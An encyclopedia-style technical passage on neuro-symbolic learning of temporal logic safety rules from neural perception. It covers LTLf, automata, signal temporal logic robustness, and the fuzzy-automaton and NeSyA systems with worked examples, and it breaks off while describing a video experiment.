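# Neuro-symbolic learning of temporal logic safety constraints from neural perception

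## Safety rules over time and what a neural network must supply to check them

Neuro-symbolic learning of temporal safety constraints is an area of artificial intelligence research that combines neural networks with temporal logic. The network turns raw data, such as camera images or sound, into estimates of what is true at each moment. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, expresses the safety rule, such as not speeding up in the step after a warning. Researchers use both because a network alone contains no exact statement of the rule it should follow, and a logical formula applies to raw data such as a photograph only after something translates the data into the formula's vocabulary.

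Many safety rules concern more than one moment. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Sequence Classification with Relational and Temporal Knowledge* (Lorello, Lippi and Melacci, 2025) describes a site where several cameras watch automated guided vehicles. Checking whether two vehicles are about to collide concerns only the present moment. But at certain checkpoints, the system must also verify that the vehicles carried out their tasks in a particular order, which requires some memory of earlier observations.

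### Traces and temporal operators

A temporal rule is built from atomic propositions, or symbols, which are statements that are either true or false at a given moment, such as "the road is blocked". A trace records which symbols are true at each time step. With three symbols, there are 2³ = 8 combinations at each step, and so 8ⁿ possible traces of length n.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) began as a specification language for concurrent programs, which may run forever, and its traces are therefore infinite. Car journeys, factory jobs and video clips end. In 2013 De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, examined what happens to the logic when its traces end too. This version goes by the name LTLf, with the f for "finite". It keeps the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and adds operators that refer to other steps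 of the trace. For any formulas φ and ψ, at a given step:

- X φ ("next") is true if there is a next step and φ is true in it.
- N φ ("weak next") is true if φ is true in the next step, or if there is no next step.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step from now up to, but not including, that one.
- F φ ("eventually") is true if φ is true now or at some later step.
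- G φ ("always") is true if φ is true now and at every later step up to the last.

A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at the trace's first step. X and U are enough to define the other temporal operators. N φ is ¬X¬φ, F φ is "true U φ", and G φ is ¬F¬φ.

Manginas, Paliouras and De Raedt (2024), in *NeSyA*, use a small driving rule as their running example: if the driver is tired or the road is blocked, the car is not fast in the next step. In LTLf the rule is

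G((tired ∨ blocked) → N ¬fast).

The table evaluates it on a trace of four steps, working from the symbols at the top to the full condition at the bottom.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tired | no | yes | no | yes |
| blocked | no | no | yes | no |
| fast | yes | yes | no | no |
| tired ∨ blocked | no | yes | yes | yes |
| N ¬fast | no | yes | yes | yes |
| (tired ∨ blocked) → N ¬fast | yes | yes | yes | yes |

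At step 1, N ¬fast is false because the car is fast at step 2, but the implication still holds because the driver is not tired and the road is not blocked. The driver is tired at step 2 and the road is blocked at step 3, and each time the car is slow one step later. At step 4 the driver is tired again, but the trace ends there, so N ¬fast is automatically true. The implication in the bottom row is true at every step, so G of it is true at step 1 and the trace satisfies the rule. On the same trace, F blocked is true because the road is blocked at step 3, and fast U blocked is true because the car is also fast at steps 1 and 2. G fast is false because the car is slow at step 3.

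If the rule used X instead of N, the same trace would break it only because the recording stopped while the driver was tired. *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, 2014) identifies this mistake in one of the standard rule patterns of DECLARE, a language for describing business processes. The pattern was meant only to forbid task b directly after task a, but its formula came from infinite traces. On finite traces it also forbids a from being the last task, since X requires a successor. None of the informal descriptions in the DECLARE literature had mentioned this side effect, which replacing X with N removes.

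### The driving rule as a three-state automaton

Checking a formula by filling in a table requires the whole trace. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) can check it one step at a time. At each step, the DFA reads which symbols are true and moves to exactly one next state from a fixed set. It accepts the trace if the automaton ends in a state marked as accepting. Every LTLf formula has a DFA that accepts exactly the traces satisfying the formula.

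The automaton for the driving rule needs three states. In "nothing pending", the previous step gave no cause for caution. In "caution pending", the driver was tired or the road was blocked at the previous step, so the car must not be fast at the present step. If the car is fast anyway, the automaton moves to "violated".

| Current state | Condition on the symbols read | Next state |
|---|---|---|
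| Nothing pending | ¬tired ∧ ¬blocked | Nothing pending |
| Nothing pending | tired ∨ blocked | Caution pending |
| Caution pending | ¬fast ∧ ¬tired ∧ ¬blocked | Nothing pending |
| Caution pending | ¬fast ∧ (tired ∨ blocked) | Caution pending |
| Caution pending | fast | Violated |
| Violated | anything | Violated |

The automaton starts in "nothing pending". On the four-step trace it stays there after step 1, moves to "caution pending" at step 2, and remains in that state at steps 3 and 4, because at each of them the car is slow but there is a new reason for caution. "Nothing pending" and "caution pending" are both accepting states, so the trace satisfies the rule. If the car had been fast at step 4, the automaton would have ended in "violated". Using X instead of N would change the automaton only by making "caution pending" non-accepting.

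Manginas and colleagues label each transition with a logical condition, as in the table, which makes their machine a symbolic automaton. A classical automaton has a separate transition from each state for every combination of symbols, which here would mean 3 × 8 = 24 transitions instead of six. The gap widens quickly because each additional symbol doubles the number of combinations. In every state, exactly one condition is true for any combination, so there is always exactly one transition to take.

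Other formulas can need far more than three states. The usual construction first builds a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states for the same input. This automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. Making it deterministic can cause a second exponential increase, because each deterministic state stands for a set of nondeterministic ones, so the final automaton is doubly exponential in the size of the formula in the worst case. For example, if the nondeterministic automaton has 2^10 (1,024) states, the deterministic one can have up to 2^1,024, a number with 309 digits. Umili, Capobianco and De Giacomo, in *Grounding LTLf Specifications in Image Sequences*, note that the automaton is often quite small in practice, and that for the DECLARE patterns its size grows only polynomially with the formula.

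### Safety, liveness and the end of the trace

Once the automaton enters "violated", it can never leave. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) uses this irreversibility to formally define safety properties for programs that run forever. A safety property excludes some "bad thing", and any run that violates it has a finite beginning after which every possible continuation also violates it. A liveness property requires some "good thing" to happen eventually, so every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies it.

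"Every p is eventually followed by s", or G(p → F s), is a liveness property in this sense. On an infinite run, no finite number of steps without s after p proves a violation, because s could still occur later. On finite traces, the formula's automaton has two states, "nothing pending" and "s pending", and only "nothing pending" accepts. Neither state is a trap like "violated", so s can still occur while the trace continues, but if the trace ends in "s pending", the formula is false. A finished recording can thus break the rule even though the violation became final only when the recording ended. De Giacomo and Vardi remark that the word "liveness" fits poorly here, since it normally describes properties that no finite run can settle.

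Some formulas lose their intended meaning on finite traces. On an infinite trace, G F φ means that φ keeps recurring forever. On a finite trace, according to De Giacomo and Vardi, both G F φ and F G φ are equivalent to φ being true at the last step. A rule intended to make a driver look back at the road repeatedly would therefore constrain only the final frame. De Giacomo and colleagues give a formula that no finite trace can satisfy. It requires that a happens, that every a has a b at the same time or later, that every b has an a at the same time or later, and that a and b never coincide. An infinite trace can satisfy it by alternating a and b, but in a finite trace, whichever comes last is not followed by the other.

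Many everyday rules mix safety with liveness, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. They give "until" as an example. *Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026) uses the factory rule "do not package until inspection has been completed". Written as ¬package U inspected, the rule has a safety part, because packaging before inspection is a violation that nothing can undo. U also requires inspection to happen eventually, which is the liveness part, so a day on which nobody inspects or packages breaks the rule. To allow such a day, the specifier must use the weak form of "until", which is also true when packaging never happens.

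### Deadlines, thresholds and signal temporal logic

LTLf is strictly less expressive than automata. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that it cannot express that a trace has even length, which a two-state automaton can check. A more practical limit for safety work is that LTLf has no measure of time beyond the order and number of steps, so "brake within two seconds" has no direct translation. If a camera delivers exactly ten frames a second, the deadline can be written as twenty steps, but the formula becomes wrong when the frame rate changes. LTLf also has no numbers, so "fast" must already be a true-or-false symbol, with its speed threshold defined outside the logic.

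Signal temporal logic (STL) addresses both. Its traces are signals, which are sequences of timestamped real-valued measurements. In the formulation in *GradSTL* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025), an atomic formula f(S) > c compares a function of the measurements with a constant, and every temporal operator has a time window. F[x,y] φ is true at time t if φ is true at some sample between t + x and t + y, and G[x,y] φ is true if φ is true at all of them.

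Besides the semantics that makes a formula true or false, STL has one that assigns it a number, called its robustness. This number measures roughly how far the signal is from changing whether the formula is true. The robustness of f(S) > c is f(S) − c. Negation flips the sign, "and" takes the minimum of the two values, G takes the minimum over its window, and F takes the maximum over its window. The formula is true if its robustness is positive and false if it is negative, but it could be either if the robustness is zero.

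The requirement that the car's speed v drop below 30 km/h within two seconds is written F[0,2](30 − v > 0). Suppose the samples are 50 km/h at 0 seconds, 41 at 0.8, 27 at 1.9 and 20 at 3.1. The last sample lies outside the window, and the others give values of −20, −11 and 3 for 30 − v. The robustness is the maximum of these, 3, so the car met the deadline with 3 km/h to spare. Had the third reading been 33, the robustness would have been −3. This margin is useful for training a network because a small change in the signal produces a small change in the margin, whereas a true-or-false verdict stays the same until it flips. The margin is in the units of the measurements, so in a rule that combines speeds with distances, the minimum compares kilometres per hour with metres unless the specifier rescales them. The margin also depends on the sampling times, and Chevallier and colleagues note that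 the choice of these times can make a formula true or false over the same underlying motion. For example, the samples don't show whether a car briefly sped up between them.

### From images to symbols

Everything so far has assumed that the symbols are known. The table for the driving rule listed when the driver was tired, and the automaton took those rows as input. A car with a camera has to infer this from images. Umili and colleagues describe a function that maps each image to the set of symbols true in it. Computing that function is called symbol grounding, and they stress that it must come before any logical reasoning, even the evaluation of a single formula.

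A neural network only approximates the function. In a worked example by Manginas and colleagues, the network's estimated probabilities for one image are 0.8 for "tired", 0.3 for "blocked" and 0.6 for "fast". The simplest way to feed the automaton is to round these numbers, which gives a tired driver, a clear road and a fast car. Rounding discards the network's uncertainty about "fast", and in the state "caution pending", whether the rule is broken depends on that symbol alone.

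Small error rates also add up over time. If a network judges each symbol correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 90 judgements right on a 30-step trace with three symbols is 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40%. Not every mistake changes the verdict, since in "nothing pending" it makes no difference whether the car is fast. But accurate perception of single frames does not ensure a reliable verdict on the sequence. Lorello and colleagues identify the interface between networks, which work with continuous numbers, and reasoning, which works with discrete symbols, as the main challenge of the field. The common response is to let the logic accept uncertain inputs, either by giving formulas degrees of truth between 0 and 1 (fuzzy semantics) or by computing the total probability of the traces that satisfy them (probabilistic semantics).

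Training the network ordinarily requires a person to label every image with its symbols. Distant supervision replaces those labels with one label for the whole sequence, "rule kept" or "rule broken". Manginas and colleagues argue that sequence labels are fewer and easier to obtain. In the factory illustration of Andreoni and colleagues, a sequence of images shows a worker packaging before inspection, so its label is "rule broken". If the network misclassifies some images so that the sequence appears compliant, the outcome computed from its predictions contradicts the label, and training uses the error to adjust those predictions.

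However, a single label carries little information. The driving rule has 64 possible two-step traces, and 24 of them break it, with a tired driver or blocked road at step 1 followed by a fast car at step 2. The label "broken" therefore leaves 24 possible readings of the two images, and "kept" leaves 40. Longer traces leave many more. When training works, it is because the network has to classify the same kind of image the same way across many sequences, and few consistent classifications fit all the labels.

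### Five meanings of "enforce"

Papers on temporal rules often use the word "enforce" for claims of very different strength. In its weakest sense, it means that the rule guides training. A differentiable form of the formula becomes part of the loss, the quantity that training reduces, and the network learns to produce outputs that satisfy the rule more often. Chevallier and colleagues use STL robustness in this way and show in a case study that a network learns to meet a given constraint. They also prove, with the theorem prover Isabelle, that their robustness function agrees with the ordinary meaning of STL and that its derivative is correct. These proofs do not establish whether the trained network will keep the rule on an input it has not seen, and the formula may play no part after training.

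A classifier of finished sequences keeps the formula in use, taking a complete recording and deciding whether the rule held. Lorello and colleagues, Manginas and colleagues, and Umili and colleagues all give their systems this task. The classifier can audit a journey but cannot change it. It is usually scored by sequence accuracy, the share of sequences judged correctly. This can differ from grounding accuracy, the share of single observations given the right symbol, because two misread images may cancel out and leave the verdict correct.

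A run-time monitor checks a rule as events unfold, using only what has happened so far. For the driving rule, it follows the automaton and raises an alarm on entering "violated", when the car is already going fast. The state "caution pending" is more useful to a driver because it gives one step of notice. For a rule like G(p → F s), the monitor cannot establish a definite breach before the trace ends; it can only report that s is still required. De Giacomo and colleagues call such a constraint "pending", and their process engine tracks it along with the tasks that are still legal.

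In machine learning, a component that removes unsafe actions from an agent's options is called a shield. Computer security has an older theory of the same idea. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied mechanisms that watch a program and stop it when its next step would break a policy. He showed that they can enforce only safety properties, because a mechanism that cannot observe a program's future steps cannot determine whether a required event will eventually happen. Adding a deadline often turns a liveness requirement into a safety property. For example, "nobody is denied a resource forever" becomes "nobody is denied it for longer than a set time".

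*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) showed that some safety properties cannot be enforced, because a mechanism can prevent some actions but only observe others. "After a failure, no login for three time units" is enforceable, since the mechanism can refuse logins. "Deliver within three time units of a request" is also a safety property, but it is violated when time passes without a delivery, and no mechanism can stop time from passing.

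By the standard of Basin and colleagues, whether the driving rule can be enforced depends on the brakes. A tired driver and a blocked road are observable but not controllable. Speed is controllable, but a heavy vehicle takes time to slow down. If one step lasts a tenth of a second, a car that is fast when the obstacle appears will still be fast in the next step whatever the shield does. The rule would then need to allow more time for slowing down, or the shield would have to act before the obstacle comes into view. Perception errors matter more here than in an audit. If the network misses the blocked road, the shield permits the dangerous speed, while a false report of a blockage makes the car slow down unnecessarily.

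The strongest claim is a proof that covers every possible run of the whole system. Schneider distinguishes theorem provers from monitors because provers analyse a description of the program in advance, while a monitor observes only the steps of the current run. For a car with a camera, the description must include the closed loop in which perception affects the car's actions and those actions affect what the camera records next. It must also include an assumption about the network, for example that it recognises a blocked road in every image the camera could produce. That assumption cannot come from the logic, because "every image of a blocked road" has no formal definition from which a prover could start.

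## A fuzzy automaton that learns symbols from labelled sequences

In 2023 Umili and colleagues applied fuzzy semantics to the automaton itself, letting its conditions and states take any value between 0 and 1. This makes the calculation differentiable at every step, so sequence labels can train the image classifier. Earlier systems had learned to recognise handwritten digits from only their sum, a task that involves no order of events. As far as Umili and colleagues knew, theirs was the first work to apply this kind of distant supervision to temporal formulas. They did not name the system, and later papers follow Manginas and colleagues in calling it FuzzyA.

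### From an image to a loss

The first part of the system is a convolutional neural network, a standard type of image classifier. It takes one image at a time and outputs a number for each symbol, which the system treats as that symbol's degree of truth. The second part is the automaton for the formula, which Umili and colleagues build before training. Training changes only the image classifier.

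To work out how far a transition condition holds, the system replaces the logical connectives with arithmetic:

- ¬a is 1 − a.
- a ∧ b is a × b.
- a ∨ b is a + b − a × b.

If a and b are exactly 0 or 1, these give the ordinary truth values, so the fuzzy automaton behaves like the original when the classifier is perfectly certain. The operators come from Logic Tensor Networks, an earlier framework that scores logical formulas this way and trains networks to raise the score. That framework does not represent time, so Umili and colleagues carry the state values forward from each image to the next, as a recurrent neural network does with its memory.

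Let S(q, t) be the degree to which the automaton is in state q after t images. At the start, the initial state has the value 1 and every other state has 0. Each image then updates the values by the rule

S(q′, t) = ⋁ [ S(q, t − 1) ∧ c(q, q′, xₜ) ],

where xₜ holds the symbol values for image t, c(q, q′, xₜ) is the value of the condition on the transition from q to q′, and the large "or" runs over every state q with a transition to q′. In words, the automaton is in q′ to the extent that it was in some earlier state and the condition for moving from there to q′ holds.

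After the last image, the fuzzy "or" of all accepting states is the value of the verdict "rule kept", and the fuzzy "or" of the remaining states is the value of "rule broken". The loss is 1 minus the value of the verdict that matches the label. Training backpropagates this loss through all the time steps to the classifier's outputs and adjusts the classifier to reduce it.

### The driving rule on two uncertain images

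The driving rule from the previous section illustrates these formulas. In Manginas and colleagues' example, the classifier outputs [0.8, 0.3, 0.6] for [tired, blocked, fast] on the first image and [0.7, 0.9, 0.3] on the second.

The automaton starts in the state "nothing pending". For the first image, the condition for staying there, ¬tired ∧ ¬blocked, has the value 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The condition for moving to "caution pending", tired ∨ blocked, has the value 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.24 = 0.86. No transition leads from "nothing pending" to "violated", so the speed in the first image has no effect.

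For the second image, the same two conditions have the values 0.03 and 0.97. The transitions out of "caution pending" now matter too, with values of 0.7 × 0.03 = 0.021 for returning to "nothing pending", 0.7 × 0.97 = 0.679 for staying, and 0.3 for moving to "violated". The route into "caution pending" from "nothing pending" has the value 0.14 × 0.97 = 0.136, and the route from "caution pending" itself has the value 0.86 × 0.679 = 0.584. The new value of "caution pending" is the fuzzy "or" of these two, 0.640.

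| State | Start | After image 1 | After image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing pending | 1 | 0.14 | 0.022 |
| Caution pending | 0 | 0.86 | 0.640 |
| Violated | 0 | 0 | 0.258 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |

The first two states are accepting, so the value of "rule kept" is 0.022 + 0.640 − 0.022 × 0.640, or about 0.648. If the label is "kept", the loss is 0.352. If it is "broken", the loss is 1 − 0.258 = 0.742.

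The derivatives show how training on the label "broken" would change the classifier's outputs. The value 0.258 is the product of 0.86, the evidence for caution in the first image, and 0.3, the evidence for speed in the second. Raising "fast" in the second image by 0.01 would add 0.0086 to it. The same increase in "tired" in the first image would add 0.0021, and in "blocked" 0.0006. The other three outputs have no influence, which is correct because they don't affect whether a two-step sequence breaks the rule. But the label doesn't specify whether the driver was tired or the road was blocked, and the update favours whichever already has the higher output. If the driver was alert and the road was blocked, the update would mostly strengthen a mistake, and training on other sequences would have to correct it.

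### Where the missing 0.08 goes

After two images the state values add up to only 0.92. The automaton cannot have been in "nothing pending" and "caution pending" at the same time, so the two routes into "caution pending" exclude each other and their values should add up to 0.720. The fuzzy "or" subtracts 0.079 for an overlap that cannot occur. It makes a similar, smaller deduction when it combines the two accepting states. Treating the outputs as independent probabilities and adding the exclusive cases gives an exact value of 0.742 for "rule kept".

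Umili and colleagues refer in passing to the state values as probabilities, but the values do not behave that way. Casone and Peñaloza note in *Deep Weighted Finite Automata* that fuzzy semantics gives a system's output no formal probabilistic interpretation. A value of 0.648 therefore does not mean there is a 65% chance that the driver kept the rule, and an alarm threshold based on that reading would be unjustified.

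The deductions can also build up over a sequence. Suppose the classifier is certain that the car is never fast and the road is never blocked, but gives "tired" the value 0.5 in every image. The rule is certainly kept, since only a fast car can break it. Yet the fuzzy value of "rule kept" is 0.75 after one image, 0.58 after four and about 0.20 after thirty. The effect disappears when every output is close to 0 or 1, so a classifier can reduce the loss on such a sequence by becoming more certain about tiredness, in either direction. This may help training, but the added certainty comes from the arithmetic rather than from information about the driver.

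A related problem is that two conditions with the same logical meaning can have different fuzzy values. For example, "tired ∨ blocked" is logically equivalent to an "or" of three exclusive cases: only tired, only blocked, or both. With outputs of 0.8 for "tired" and 0.3 for "blocked", these cases have the values 0.56, 0.06 and 0.24, and their fuzzy "or" is 0.69 instead of 0.86. The result therefore depends partly on how the software that builds the automaton writes its conditions.

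### Twenty process rules on handwritten digits

For their main experiment, Umili and colleagues used 20 formulas from DECLARE, the business-process language. A typical one is "response", G(a → F b), the liveness example from the previous section. The symbols were the digits 0 and 1. For each formula, they generated every possible trace of length 1 to 4, labelled it as accepted or rejected, and replaced each symbol with an image of that digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The classifier received a label for the last step of each sequence but no labels for individual images.

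The experiments used three versions of the data. The "complete" version used half of the traces and 85% of the images for training, while the "restricted" version used 40% of the traces and 15% of the images. In both, each image shows exactly one digit, as DECLARE assumes that exactly one symbol is true at each step. This assumption doesn't hold in the "multi-label" version, which added black images, in which neither symbol is true, and images of a zero and a one on top of each other, in which both are. Test sequences always combined unseen traces with unseen images.

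These problems are small: with one digit per image there are only 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 traces, so the model trained on 15 of them in the complete-data setting and 12 in the restricted one. The multi-label setting has 340 traces.

The comparison system used the same image classifier followed by an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that has to learn the temporal pattern from the examples. The fuzzy automaton classified sequences better on average in all three settings. *Grounding LTLf specifications in images*, an earlier workshop paper (Umili, Capobianco and De Giacomo, 2022), breaks the result down by formula. The fuzzy automaton did better on all 20 formulas with the complete data, on 19 with the restricted data and on 18 with the multi-label data. On the complete data it reached its best accuracy within a couple of passes through the training set, while the LSTM was slower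 or overfitted.

Unsurprisingly, the fuzzy automaton outperformed the LSTM. The automaton was given the formula, while the LSTM had to infer it from a dozen or so distinct traces. The experiment is good evidence that knowing the formula helps, but we can learn little from it about whether fuzzy arithmetic is the best way to use the formula, since no other system in the comparison had it.

More interestingly, the classifier learned to tell the digits apart without any image labels. Two reporting choices make this result look somewhat better than it was. First, the researchers trained each method ten times per formula and dataset, from different random starting points, and kept the best eight runs. They did the same for the LSTM, so the ranking probably holds, but a method that failed completely in two of its ten runs would show no failures. Second, in the workshop paper, Umili and colleagues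 plotted the distance of the image accuracy from 50%, added to 50, so that 0% correct counts as 100%. They did this because, for some formulas, the classifier can call every zero a one and every one a zero and still classify the sequences correctly. The plotted value measures whether the classifier separated the two digits, and it can never fall below 50%.

By that measure, it separated them for every formula except "choice", F a ∨ F b, which requires a or b to occur at some point. When every image shows one or the other, every sequence satisfies this formula, so the labels contain no information. Choice had the highest sequence accuracy and the lowest image accuracy of all the formulas.

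### A grid world with lava

The task in the second experiment is closer to a safety rule. In a small grid world modelled on Minecraft, an agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem in either order and then go to a door, without ever stepping on lava. The images show the whole scene, and the five symbols represent what is in the agent's cell: a pickaxe, a gem, lava, a door or nothing.

In this experiment, Umili and colleagues gave each state of the automaton a reward equal to minus the number of transitions still needed to finish the task, with a fixed penalty once the task has become impossible. They labelled every step of a sequence with its reward, which gave the classifier much more guidance than in the digit experiment, where only the end of each sequence had a label. The update rule is the same, but the system applies the loss at each step. The data consisted of 40 episodes of 30 steps,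 half of them successful. Training used 80% of the episodes, which left eight for testing.

The LSTM system reached a sequence accuracy of only 40%. It almost never predicted the rewards −1 and −2, which were the rarest in the data. The fuzzy automaton did not have this problem, because it gets the connection between states and rewards from the specification rather than learning it from frequencies. It reached high sequence accuracy, though its image accuracy stayed below 100% because the task treats the gem and the pickaxe alike.

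The fuzzy value in the tiredness example had also fallen to 0.20 after thirty steps. The good result here is consistent with that calculation because labels at every step correct the classifier early in the sequence, before the deductions have built up. Once the classifier's outputs are nearly certain, there is little left to deduct.

### Reruns and repairs

In 2023, Umili and colleagues demonstrated that a known temporal formula and sequence labels can be enough to train an image classifier, at least for two symbols over four steps, or for five symbols with a label at each step. They did not prove that training finds the right symbols.

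*T-ILR* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on the 20 DECLARE formulas and reported lower results for the 2023 method, with an average test accuracy of 84.12% with one digit per image and 76.83% with the multi-label data. The scoring may explain part of the gap, because a run that swaps zeros and ones counts as 100% in the 2022 plots but as 0% under ordinary image accuracy.

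Most recent comparisons use a modified version of the system, which differs from the original in two ways, according to the 2026 paper by Andreoni and colleagues. After each image, it rescales the state values with a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, so the total doesn't shrink over a long sequence. It also replaces the loss with binary cross-entropy, applied to the plain sum of the accepting states. Cross-entropy grows without limit as the system becomes confident in the wrong verdict, while the old loss never exceeds 1, so bad mistakes now produce a much stronger correction.

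Accounts of the old loss differ. The 2023 paper joins the accepting states with "or" for a kept rule and the non-accepting states with "or" for a broken one. Andreoni and colleagues describe an "exclusive or" of the accepting states for a kept rule and a requirement that every accepting state be false for a broken one. This requirement would work badly with shrinking totals. In the tiredness example, the accepting states are so low after thirty images that "broken" would get a value of about 0.80, although the rule was certainly kept. Whichever form the original code used, the repairs raised image accuracy from 44.5% to 97.4% on one set of digit tasks with four classes. Andreoni and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the new loss.

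## An automaton that computes the probability that a rule was kept

Manginas and colleagues use a sum in place of the fuzzy "or" that made the automaton's total shrink, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add. Their system, NeSyA (short for "neurosymbolic automata"), keeps the trainable image network and the fixed automaton. It treats the network's outputs as probabilities and uses them to compute the probability that the whole sequence satisfies the rule.

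### Weighted model counting

The calculation starts with the transition conditions. In the driving rule, the automaton stays in "caution pending" if ¬fast ∧ (tired ∨ blocked) is true. Of the eight combinations of the three symbols, three make this condition true. For the first image of the driving example, the network's outputs are 0.8 for "tired", 0.3 for "blocked" and 0.6 for "fast", so the three combinations have these probabilities:

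- only tired: 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.224
- only blocked: 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.024
- tired and blocked: 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.096

The condition's probability is their sum, 0.344. This procedure is weighted model counting, where a "model" of a formula means a combination of symbols that makes it true. In general,

P(φ) = Σ [ ∏ pᵢ × ∏ (1 − pⱼ) ],

where the sum runs over all models of φ, i runs over the symbols that are true in the model, and j over those that are false. Two conditions with the same logical meaning have the same models and therefore always get the same probability, which fuzzy semantics does not ensure.

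Listing the models becomes impractical as the number of symbols grows, since thirty symbols already have more than a billion combinations of truth values. Lorello and colleagues note that weighted model counting is #P-complete in general, which means it is as hard as any problem of counting solutions that can each be checked efficiently. No known method is fast for every formula.

NeSyA therefore rewrites each condition once, before training, as a circuit of "and" and "or" gates. The inputs of an "and" gate must share no symbols, so that NeSyA can multiply their probabilities, and the inputs of an "or" gate must never be true together, so that it can add their probabilities. The expression "tired ∨ blocked" fails the requirement for "or" gates, but the equivalent "tired ∨ (¬tired ∧ blocked)" meets it. The probability of the whole condition is then 0.4 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.344, computed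 without listing the models.

Evaluating such a circuit takes time proportional to its size. Its derivatives are also easy to compute, because it contains only sums, products and terms of the form 1 − p. In this example, raising the probability of "tired" by 0.01 raises the condition's probability by 0.0028, and raising the probability of "fast" by 0.01 lowers it by 0.0086. The underlying problem is still hard, since some formulas can only be represented by enormous circuits. But the circuit has to be found only once, while training evaluates it for every image in every pass through the data.

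### From conditions to states

Let αₜ(q) be the probability that the automaton is in state q after t images. At the start, α₀ is 1 for the initial state and 0 for all others. Each new image updates the probabilities by the rule

αₜ₊₁(q) = Σ αₜ(q′) × P(δ(q′, q)),

where the sum runs over all states q′, and δ(q′, q) is the condition on the transition from q′ to q, evaluated with the network's outputs for image t + 1. This is the fuzzy update rule with the large "or" replaced by a sum and the conditions evaluated by weighted model counting.

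In the driving example, the first image moves the automaton from "nothing pending" to a probability of 0.14 for staying there and 0.86 for "caution pending". The outputs for the second image are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3, which give these transition probabilities:

| From | To nothing pending | To caution pending | To violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing pending | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Caution pending | 0.021 | 0.679 | 0.3 |
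| Violated | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new state probabilities are:

- nothing pending: 0.14 × 0.03 + 0.86 × 0.021 = 0.022
- caution pending: 0.14 × 0.97 + 0.86 × 0.679 = 0.720
- violated: 0.86 × 0.3 = 0.258

The first two states are accepting, so the probability that the driver kept the rule is 0.742, compared with 0.648 from the fuzzy automaton. Both automata give every transition the same value in this example, so the whole difference comes from adding the probabilities of the routes.

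The state probabilities now sum to 1 after every update. For any combination of symbols, exactly one transition condition from each state is true, so each row of the table sums to 1 and an update only moves probability between states. In the earlier example of a car that is certainly never fast, with "tired" at 0.5 in every image, NeSyA gives "rule kept" a probability of exactly 1 after any number of images.

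Manginas and colleagues prove that αₜ(q) is the total probability of all traces of length t that take the automaton from its initial state to q. A trace has one combination of symbols for each step, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of those combinations. The proof is by induction. For one step, the claim is the definition of weighted model counting. Suppose it holds for t steps. A trace of t + 1 steps that ends in q consists of a trace of t steps that ends in a state q′, followed by one combination that satisfies the condition for moving from q′ to q. Because the automaton is deterministic, the shorter trace ends in only one state, so the sum in the update rule counts every longer trace exactly once.

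In the example, the 24 two-step traces that break the rule have a total probability of 0.258, and the 40 that keep it have a total of 0.742. Thirty images have 2⁹⁰ possible traces (about 10²⁷), but the recursion needs only thirty updates of three numbers.

Training uses binary cross-entropy. If the label is "kept", the loss is −ln 0.742, or about 0.30, and if it is "broken", the loss is −ln 0.258, or about 1.35. The error passes back through the updates and circuits to the network.

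### Driving rules made of emojis

Manginas and colleagues tested NeSyA on an artificial version of the driving task. Each image contains one emoji per symbol, with different emojis for true and false, and random noise over the whole image. They wrote three patterns of increasing difficulty, with three, four and six automaton states and three, four and five symbols. For each pattern, they generated a training set and a test set, each with 100 sequences that satisfy the pattern and 100 that do not. They compared NeSyA with the original fuzzy automaton, using its developers' published code. The table gives the average sequence accuracy over five runs.

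| Length | System | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | NeSyA | 1.0 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| 10 | Fuzzy automaton | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 20 | NeSyA | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 20 | Fuzzy automaton | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 30 | NeSyA | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 30 | Fuzzy automaton | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Half of the test sequences satisfy the pattern, so at length 30 the fuzzy automaton did no better than chance on pattern 3 and barely better on pattern 2. This is roughly what one would expect if its totals shrink with every image. But on pattern 1 it did worst at length 20 and was almost perfect at length 30, so length alone does not explain the failures. NeSyA was also less consistent on the longest sequences, where its score of 0.94 had a standard deviation of 0.11 across the five runs.

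The comparison also changes both the semantics and the loss. Andreoni and colleagues credit cross-entropy with most of the improvement in the repaired fuzzy automaton, so the gap in the table cannot all be evidence for probabilistic semantics.

The evidence on speed is cleaner. DeepStochLog, a neuro-symbolic language based on grammars, computes the same probabilities as NeSyA and reaches the same accuracy, so only the method of calculation differs. On the hardest pattern at length 30, NeSyA took 0.08 seconds to update the network on a batch of 16 sequences, and DeepStochLog took about 30 seconds. DeepProbLog, an older and more general system that combines networks with logic programs, took 140 seconds for a single sequence of 15 images under the simplest pattern, while NeSyA took 0.02 seconds. Neither DeepStochLog nor DeepProbLog is designed around automata. At length 30, NeSyA trained in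 under four minutes, while the fuzzy automaton took 32 to 87 minutes.

### Meeting and moving on video

The second experiment used real video from CAVIAR, a collection of annotated scenes in which people walk, run, stop and meet. The task was to label every frame according to whether a pair of people is "meeting", "moving" (together) or doing neither. NeSyA's network takes a cropped image of each person and estimates whether that person is walking, running, active or inactive. The system also receives a ready-made symbol that indicates whether the two people are close to each other. An automaton with three states, one for each label, then tracks the pair's activity from frame to frame.

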